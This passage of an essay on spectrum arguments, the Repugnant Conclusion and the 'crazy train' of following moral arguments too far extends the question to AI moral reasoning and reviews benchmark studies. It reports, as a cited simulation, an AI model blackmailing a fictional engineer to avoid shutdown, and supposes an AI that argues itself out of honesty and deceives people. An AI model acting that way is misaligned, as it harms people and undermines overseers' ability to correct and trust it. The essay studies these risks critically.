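A direct test could show people the 24 steps, transitivity and the endpoint judgment, point out the conflict, and let them revise any of these claims or none. The analysis would have to account for chance, because a participant who picked one of the 26 claims at random would pick a step about 92 percent of the time. The results would also depend on whether people could answer "some step is wrong, but I don't know which", and on whether they saw the endpoint first or last.

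### What people revise and what they should revise

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show which judgment is mistaken. For example, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare a civilization of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with one that contained the same people and another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants preferred the second civilization, apparently because its average is slightly less terrible. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms, the same participants said it would be bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than the current average. About 35 percent gave conflicting answers.

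Here the principle looks right and the judgment about the case looks wrong, because adding a thousand people in near-maximal agony helps nobody. Participants who followed the usual pattern and dropped the principle would be giving up the better of their two beliefs. How often people revise principles is therefore poor evidence that principles deserve less trust.

People's judgments about happy populations also conflicted. In the abstract, they thought it good to add people whose lives are worth living but less happy than average. But when they compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with the same people plus another 1,000 at level 10, they preferred the smaller civilization. This bears on the first step of Huemer's two-step argument, which adds people with low but positive welfare while slightly benefiting everyone else. Huemer can cite people's acceptance of the general idea, and his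 opponents can cite their rejection of it in a concrete case. Prompting people to reflect moved their answers towards Huemer's side, but the average remained below the midpoint.

Experiments are more useful for testing specific explanations of why a judgment seems true. Voorhoeve's proposal implies that people who accept a step because they ignore a small loss should find the step less attractive when they have to describe the loss. Huemer's proposal that we underrate poor lives implies that people should object less to P24 once they understand that its inhabitants are glad to be alive. If either prediction came true, people whose judgments changed would have reason to trust their original judgments less.

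Readers can try a small version of this themselves by answering the questions in a different order, calculating totals as well as averages, and checking how they imagine a life at welfare 4. If their judgment about a step or the endpoint depends on these details, they should not use it to overrule a judgment that stays the same.

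## The "crazy train" worry: people and AI systems that follow arguments too far

In experiments, most people give up a principle when it conflicts with their judgment about a case. A few people keep the principle and accept the surprising conclusion, and then meet another argument that starts from that conclusion and leads to a stranger one.

### The train to crazy town

In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Cotra compared this kind of reasoning to a train going to crazy town. She was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that expected to give away billions of dollars and wanted to do as much good as possible with the money. Pursuing this aim kept leading its staff away from ordinary charity.

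One argument was that far more animals than people live in terrible conditions, and helping them can be very cheap. Even someone who thinks an animal matters 1 percent as much as a person may therefore have to spend most of their money on animals. Another was that if extra happy lives make the world better, and our descendants could settle other star systems, nearly everything of value may lie in the far future. Nearly all the money should then go towards preventing human extinction. Some of Cotra's colleagues got off the train before this stop and others stayed on. She added that there might be further stops.

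People who got off the train cared about future generations in an ordinary way but distrusted an argument for dropping every other goal they thought worthwhile. They usually had no rival theory, and Cotra doubted that rigorous philosophy would support their position. She still thought a foundation had good reason not to stake everything on one philosophical argument.

The economist Tyler Cowen often raises a much more extreme case, a bet in which pressing a button gives a 51 percent chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Each press raises the expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, by 2 percent. Someone who always maximizes expected value will therefore keep pressing. After 24 presses, the expected value is 61 percent higher, and the chance that anything still exists is about one in ten million.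 Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, recalls that a prominent advocate for the far future, who later went to prison after gambling with his customers' deposits, said he would take such a bet.

### Whether there is a principled place to get off

Cowen has argued since the 1990s that people who give weight to total welfare cannot simply get off where they like. Peter McLaughlin later applied the argument to effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He suggested that the train might be an express, with no stops before the end of the line. The argument goes as follows:

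1. Suppose a moral theory can compare any two options, and that it counts welfare as one of several things that matter.
2. Take an option A that is better than B in every respect except welfare. It might be fairer, for example, and contain nobody in torment.
3. Keep adding welfare to B and leave everything else the same.
4. If B eventually becomes better than A, enough welfare can outweigh everything else.
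5. If B never becomes better, each extra unit of welfare must count for less and less, until further units count for almost nothing.

Effective altruists do not want to accept either result. They want other values to limit the pursuit of welfare, but they also think helping a million people is far more important than helping a thousand, however many people already exist.

The argument does not account for lexical views. Someone who sets a threshold at welfare 50, for example, can compare any two populations and count each extra life at welfare 4 for as much as the one before, and still hold that no number of those lives would be better than P0. The dilemma arises only if every value can be placed on a single number line. McLaughlin accepts that giving some values infinite weight would avoid the dilemma, but he doubts that any plausible rule of this sort would help with cases like the button.

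He is probably right about the button, but that case needs an assumption about risk that the Repugnant Conclusion does not. The stops discussed here seem to need new premises, although McLaughlin suggests that each stop follows from the same starting point without any.

| Stop | A premise it adds | Who could reject the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Repugnant Conclusion | Enough slightly good lives outweigh any number of excellent ones | Someone who thinks the best things in life are lexically better |
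| Very Repugnant Conclusion | Enough slightly good lives also outweigh terrible ones | Someone who gives suffering extra weight |
| Spending almost everything on preventing extinction | We can predictably affect whether the far future goes well | Someone who distrusts such long-range predictions |
| Pressing the button repeatedly | A gamble is worth exactly its expected value, however large the stakes | Someone who is averse to risk |

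A passenger can therefore accept one stop and refuse the next without contradiction. They also have a reason to become less confident with each stop. If someone is 80 percent sure of each of these four premises and their doubts are independent, they should be 41 percent sure that all four are true.

McLaughlin gets off the train by denying that a moral theory must rank every pair of options. He thinks some values are incommensurable, so we have to use judgment when they conflict. He borrows a point from the philosopher Bernard Williams, that it can be principled to insist on a line somewhere even if no principle determines exactly where. Someone who draws such a line should still be able to say what sort of loss the calculation leaves out, as should someone who rejects a step in a spectrum argument without naming which one. Otherwise, someone who enjoys meat could declare that an argument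 has gone too far just when it applies to farm animals.

### Believing a conclusion without acting on it

Richard Yetter Chappell, a moral philosopher, thinks people can stay on the train in their beliefs if they limit how they act on them. In a June 2026 post, he writes that someone who accepts every argument they cannot refute is an "easy dupe", at the mercy of anyone who argues better. He also criticizes dogmatists who always defer to common sense, since they would have accepted slavery when most people did.

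Chappell noticed while teaching that students reason worst about charity and eating meat, because they feel they have to defend what they already do. He would rather they admitted they do less than they should and put the matter on a moral to-do list. People can consider a conclusion more honestly when they don't have to act on it at once.

This does not settle how to spend money when someone is unsure which moral view is right. A common proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting what is at stake on each view by one's credence in that view. Suppose someone has a credence of 60 percent in a view that focuses on people alive today, 30 percent in one that focuses on animals, and 10 percent in one that focuses on the far future. If a thousand times as much is at stake on the last view as on either of the others, it contributes 100 to the calculation while they contribute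 0.6 and 0.3, so all the money goes to the view the person finds least likely.

Chappell prefers worldview diversification, which Open Philanthropy had already practised. The person imagines a separate agent for each view and gives each agent a share of the budget roughly proportional to the person's credence in that view, here 60, 30 and 10 percent. The far future gets some of the money, but not all of it, however large the claimed stakes. Chappell thinks this protects against both errors, because a strange view that deserves some credence always has some influence on the budget without fully controlling it.

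He adds a stricter rule for arguments that recommend violence, theft or gambling with everyone's future. People who calculate that they should break an important moral norm for the greater good are usually mistaken, and they cannot tell from their own reasoning whether they are the exception. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a norm is for the best in one situation in a thousand, and that a careful person always recognizes such a situation but also mistakes 1 percent of the others for one. In a thousand situations, they will decide to break the norm about 11 times and be right once, so they should distrust the calculation even though it is 99 percent accurate.

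Chappell's test is whether the case is a legitimate exception by commonsense standards, such as lying to a murderer about where the victim is hiding. He thinks people can accept this test without giving up consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter in the end. Most opponents of consequentialism also allow people to break moral rules when enough is at stake, so they too need a reason to distrust calculations that favor breaking them.

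### Objections to Chappell's answer

One reader of Chappell's post replied that maximizing expected choiceworthiness already leads to some diversification, because the best opportunities run out as a cause receives more money. Another answered that most donors give too little for this to matter. If the second reader is right, a small donor needs another reason to divide their giving. Chappell allows that it may be best for an individual to give everything to a neglected cause if this makes society's overall spending more balanced.

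It is also unclear how to set the shares. Chappell admits that basing them on credence alone, and ignoring the stakes, is partly arbitrary. Cotra discussed a more elaborate method, which imagines the worldviews as parties who make a fair bargain before they learn the facts. If there turned out to be no animals, for example, the animal-focused party would give its money to the others. But applying this to the actual world would require knowing what the parties expected beforehand. Cotra did not know whether to regard the number of animals on factory farms as higher or lower than the parties should have expected.

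McLaughlin raises a deeper difficulty. In his view, methods that stop one moral theory from swamping the rest do so by refusing to put all the theories on one scale. He asks why, if people may do that between theories, they may not also do it within ethics itself. Someone could then say that friendship and mild pleasure are incommensurable and get off the train much earlier. Chappell can reply that he divides resources because we are unreliable, which does not imply that the values themselves are incommensurable. This seems a good reply, but it also means that his method doesn't help us decide whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true.

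The test of common sense will prevent most harmful norm-breaking, but it will sometimes also prevent the kind that later generations admire. His own example of slavery shows this. People who helped slaves to escape were breaking the law and the norms of many of their neighbours, who would not have recognized an exception.

Finally, reluctance to act on a belief can be evidence about whether it is correct. One effective altruist has described deciding that the best future would be a universe full of tiny computers in constant bliss, and that their life's goal should be to help bring it about. They then did nothing about it. When they asked themselves why, they realized that the prospect made them sad, and they concluded that utilitarianism only approximately described what they valued. If they had accepted the conclusion as true but decided not to act on it, they might never have re-examined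 it. But people also put off acting on correct beliefs, so reluctance is only a reason to check the belief.

### Why AI systems will have to extend moral concepts

The same problem arises for AI systems that reason about ethics. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) argues that they will often have to do so where people can offer little guidance. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

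Carlsmith compares philosophy to what AI researchers call out-of-distribution generalization, or how a system behaves in cases unlike those it learned from. Our judgments about familiar cases are like training data. When we ask whether using pigs in medical experiments is permissible, we have to extend concepts we learned elsewhere, and people who began with the same judgments may extend them differently. There may be no objectively correct extension, but we could still care a great deal that an AI extends our concepts as we would on reflection. Carlsmith calls this "human-like" philosophy.

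His main example is manipulation. We know that brainwashing is wrong, but we have no clear account of when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. An AI that could predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser would face this question constantly. Often it could not just ask us, because the case might be too complicated to explain or there might not be enough time. It might also predict that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no, so its choice of wording would influence the answer.

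Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI needs to be able to do philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and it needs to actually reason that way when it matters. He expects advanced systems to acquire the ability eventually and thinks the disposition is harder. A system might know how people would extend the concept of honesty and still extend it differently. He also mentions a case much like the crazy train, in which an AI starts out committed to honesty, reflects further, decides that other considerations outweigh it, and begins to deceive people.

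He does not think everything depends on getting philosophy right. We don't need a subtle theory to see that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives. Many mistakes about unusual cases also do little harm, and a well-behaved AI that is unsure can often ask. He therefore suggests first building AIs that reliably avoid the obvious dangers, and then using them to help with the harder questions. Manipulation worries him partly because it can't be left for the second step, since the AIs that help with the research could already be able to manipulate the researchers.

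### Whether AI could find the right answers

*Can AI do philosophy?* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) focuses more on whether AI could discover moral truths. The author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote it as a guest of the research organization Forethought, and it does not state Forethought's own position. The author sees about a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if that fails, they expect AIs to get closer to the right answers than humans do.

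Part of the case is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection did not favour people for having correct views about philosophy, but it gave them a general ability to reason, and that ability led to some philosophical knowledge. Training might do the same for AI. Bentham's Bulldog also considers two ways to improve the odds:

- Philosophers could grade AIs on how well they reason, without requiring them to agree with the philosophers. The AIs that did best would then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on graders being able to recognize reasoning better than their own.
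- In a plan that the author credits to Carl Shulman, developers would build several AIs with different approaches to reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions, and others to simple theories. The developers would find out which approach does best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust it on ethics.

The plans have trouble with the hardest part of spectrum arguments. The verdict on the Repugnant Conclusion can depend on how much weight simplicity gets, and Shulman's plan would set that weight by what works in fields like physics. But a preference for simple theories might succeed in physics because the laws of nature are simple, and we do not know whether morality is. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about questions we can check may not work best for other questions, and that even a perfect reasoner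 might need to start from the right moral intuitions. Grading the quality of reasoning has a similar limit, since an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might get equally high marks.

Suppose a future AI studied the 24-step chain and concluded that P24 is better than P0. Bentham's Bulldog would check whether AIs built in very different ways agreed. Bentham's Bulldog would also expect a superintelligence to be free of familiar biases such as neglect of scale, so its conclusion would support Huemer's diagnosis. Carlsmith would ask whether we would accept the AI's reasoning if we fully understood it. Either test could mislead us. AIs that learned from the same human writing might agree because they share a mistake, and a persuasive AI might lead people to accept bad reasoning even after reflection.

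### Two errors that cost more in an AI

An AI that accepted any argument it could not refute would make the mistake of Chappell's easy dupe on a larger scale. When one person talks themselves into something terrible, friends can object, and most people hesitate before acting. Copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses, so an argument that misled one copy would probably mislead the others, and they could act on it within seconds. A widely used model also receives far more arguments than a person does. If each of 300 unsound arguments had an independent 1 percent chance of being too subtle for the model to refute, the model would have about a 95 percent chance of accepting at least one.

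The opposite error is to dismiss a conclusion that is surprising but true. A stubborn person does limited damage, because others disagree and new generations grow up with different views. If millions of people took moral advice from a few models whose advice always matched present common sense, people might correct its mistakes more slowly. Common sense is also little help with new questions, such as whether some computer programs can suffer. Carlsmith worries about wrong answers that become permanent, for example in decisions about how to govern space. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that getting such questions wrong could mean losing most of the future's potential value.

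Training AIs to do as Chappell suggests might avoid both errors. An AI could say that it finds no flaw in an argument, report honestly how confident it is in the conclusion, and still decline to do anything drastic. This would let people learn from surprising arguments at little risk. It works less well for an AI whose main job is to give advice, because stating a conclusion to millions of people is itself an action with large effects. Such an AI could reduce the risk by explaining the best objections and saying how much the conclusion depends on disputed premises.

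Kelly's defence of rejecting an argument without finding its flaw rests on the reasoner's limitations, so it will become weaker for AIs than for people as AIs get better at finding flaws. If an AI could find nearly every mistake in moral arguments, its failure to find one in the chain would be much stronger evidence for the conclusion than a person's failure. But we would first need evidence that the AI had this ability in ethics, where we cannot check its answers as we can in mathematics.

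### What tests of moral reasoning have found

Tests from early 2025 suggest that models did not accept every conclusion of utilitarian reasoning. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on the two trolley cases. Seven would pull a lever to divert the trolley, and one declined to choose. Six rejected pushing a person off the footbridge, one declined to choose, and Google's Gemini endorsed it. Similarly, models tested for *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) strongly endorsed helping everyone impartially but strongly rejected harming some people to help others. That combination matches neither the views of the general public nor the main moral theories.

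This is roughly where Chappell would want them to stop. But the trolley cases are famous, so the models may have learned the usual verdicts from their training text without being able to handle an unfamiliar case.

*MoReBench* (2025) evaluates a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusion, and allows for more than one moral outlook. This is the right kind of test for the crazy train worry, because a model can reject a repugnant conclusion for a bad reason or accept it after weighing the objections carefully.

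Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether AI models reason consistently within one moral outlook. They wrote four scenarios, such as whether to tell a dying woman with dementia that her husband is dead. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the style of an outlook focused on duties, three focused on consequences and three focused on character. Three small open models each answered all 36 prompts. The researchers used another AI to help translate the answers into logical formulas, then looked for conflicts between answers to prompts with the same scenario and outlook.

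They report contradiction rates of up to 78 percent. The highest rate comes from 7 of 9 pairs of answers, all about the woman with dementia and all from the prompts about duty. Across the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 percent. The rate was 25 percent for prompts about duty, 19 percent for prompts about consequences, and 8 percent for prompts about character.

Even the lower figure may be too high. In one example, a model's answer to one prompt was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences. Its answer to another was that the choice depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these as inconsistent because one describes a fact and the other an obligation, but a person could easily say both. The prompts also differed in more than wording, since one was about whether it was right to lie to the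 woman and the other about whether it was right to tell her the truth. The study does show that small models shift their emphasis when the prompt's emphasis changes. That would matter in a spectrum argument, where each step draws attention to the gain in numbers.

The most relevant study for spectrum arguments is a test of transitivity. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety, which gives 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of examples, from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

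| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely applied | The model gives the worse wrong at least a 50% chance in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly applied | The same, with at least a 90% chance | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from switching between several consistent rankings | 13 of 60 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. Random preferences in the 21 pairs would form a consistent ranking in only about 1 in 400 sets, so 36 of 60 sets is much better than chance. But swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

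When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the model's ranking in any single set.

The researchers excluded Anthropic's models, which do not reveal answer probabilities. They had to read each answer before the model did any reasoning, so the results concern first reactions. A model that reasons before answering might be more consistent, or might only get better at defending whatever it first preferred. A model whose quick answers violate transitivity might also still accept the principle if asked about it, just as Temkin's audiences made conflicting judgments without rejecting it.

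No published test seems to have taken a current model through a spectrum argument and asked what it would revise. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) probes models' preferences by varying the parameters of a choice. Researchers could adapt that approach by lowering welfare and raising the number of individuals one step at a time. In half the trials, they could ask the model to judge the final conclusion before showing it the steps. They could also record what the model believes separately from what it would do.

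Such a test would show which claim a model gives up but not whether it was right to. To measure the two errors directly, researchers could use mathematics and probability, where they know the answers. They could mix sound arguments for surprising truths, such as Rinard's example about even numbers, with arguments that reach false conclusions through a well-hidden mistake. A model that believes whatever it cannot refute would tend to accept both kinds of conclusion, and a model that trusts its first impression would tend to reject both. Failure would be a clear warning about how the model reasons about ethics, although success would not prove that it does so well.

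### Training an AI by reflective equilibrium

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) proposes that developers treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values we want them to have, as a search for wide reflective equilibrium. He thinks they already do something similar when they collect people's judgments about good and bad answers, write principles to guide the model, and adjust its behaviour over many rounds. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles.

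Brophy thinks Constitutional AI should also revise its principles, which he describes as fixed. He would allow even the most important rules to be revised, though he would give them heavy weight. He also wants theories from psychology and other fields to help decide which human judgments to trust.

This is good advice for developers, because principles that look harmless can have terrible implications in cases nobody considered. It is better to revise such principles than to train a model to follow them anyway. The comparison also gives developers a reason to be careful about their data, since a hurried rater choosing between two answers may not meet Rawls's standard for considered judgments.

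It is less clear that the method would prevent the failures Brophy has in mind. He cites a May 2025 simulation in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and takes this to show that models need deeper moral reasoning. But it does not take deep reasoning to see that blackmail is wrong. On Carlsmith's account, this looks like a problem of disposition, and a model that can explain reflective equilibrium well could still blackmail someone.

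Coherence would not guarantee good values either. If the same training produced a model's judgments and its principles, their agreement is weak evidence that its values are good. Another worry is that there may be several equilibria. Brophy replies that we can compare them by how much they explain and how well they fit what we know from other fields. Such comparisons may rule out some equilibria, but they did not settle the choice between Huemer and Parfit.

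The greatest risk comes from who revises a moral rule and when. A model that could revise its rule against deception during a conversation might deceive someone because of a clever argument, but if nobody could ever revise the rule, the model might keep applying it in a case where it does serious harm. Developers could reduce both risks by letting the model question a rule and report cases where it seems wrong, while requiring it to keep following the rule until people have examined those cases and changed the rule themselves. Chappell also separates belief from action, but here someone other than the reasoner decides when to act on the new belief. This approach depends on developers taking the reports seriously, including those that conflict with their own moral views.
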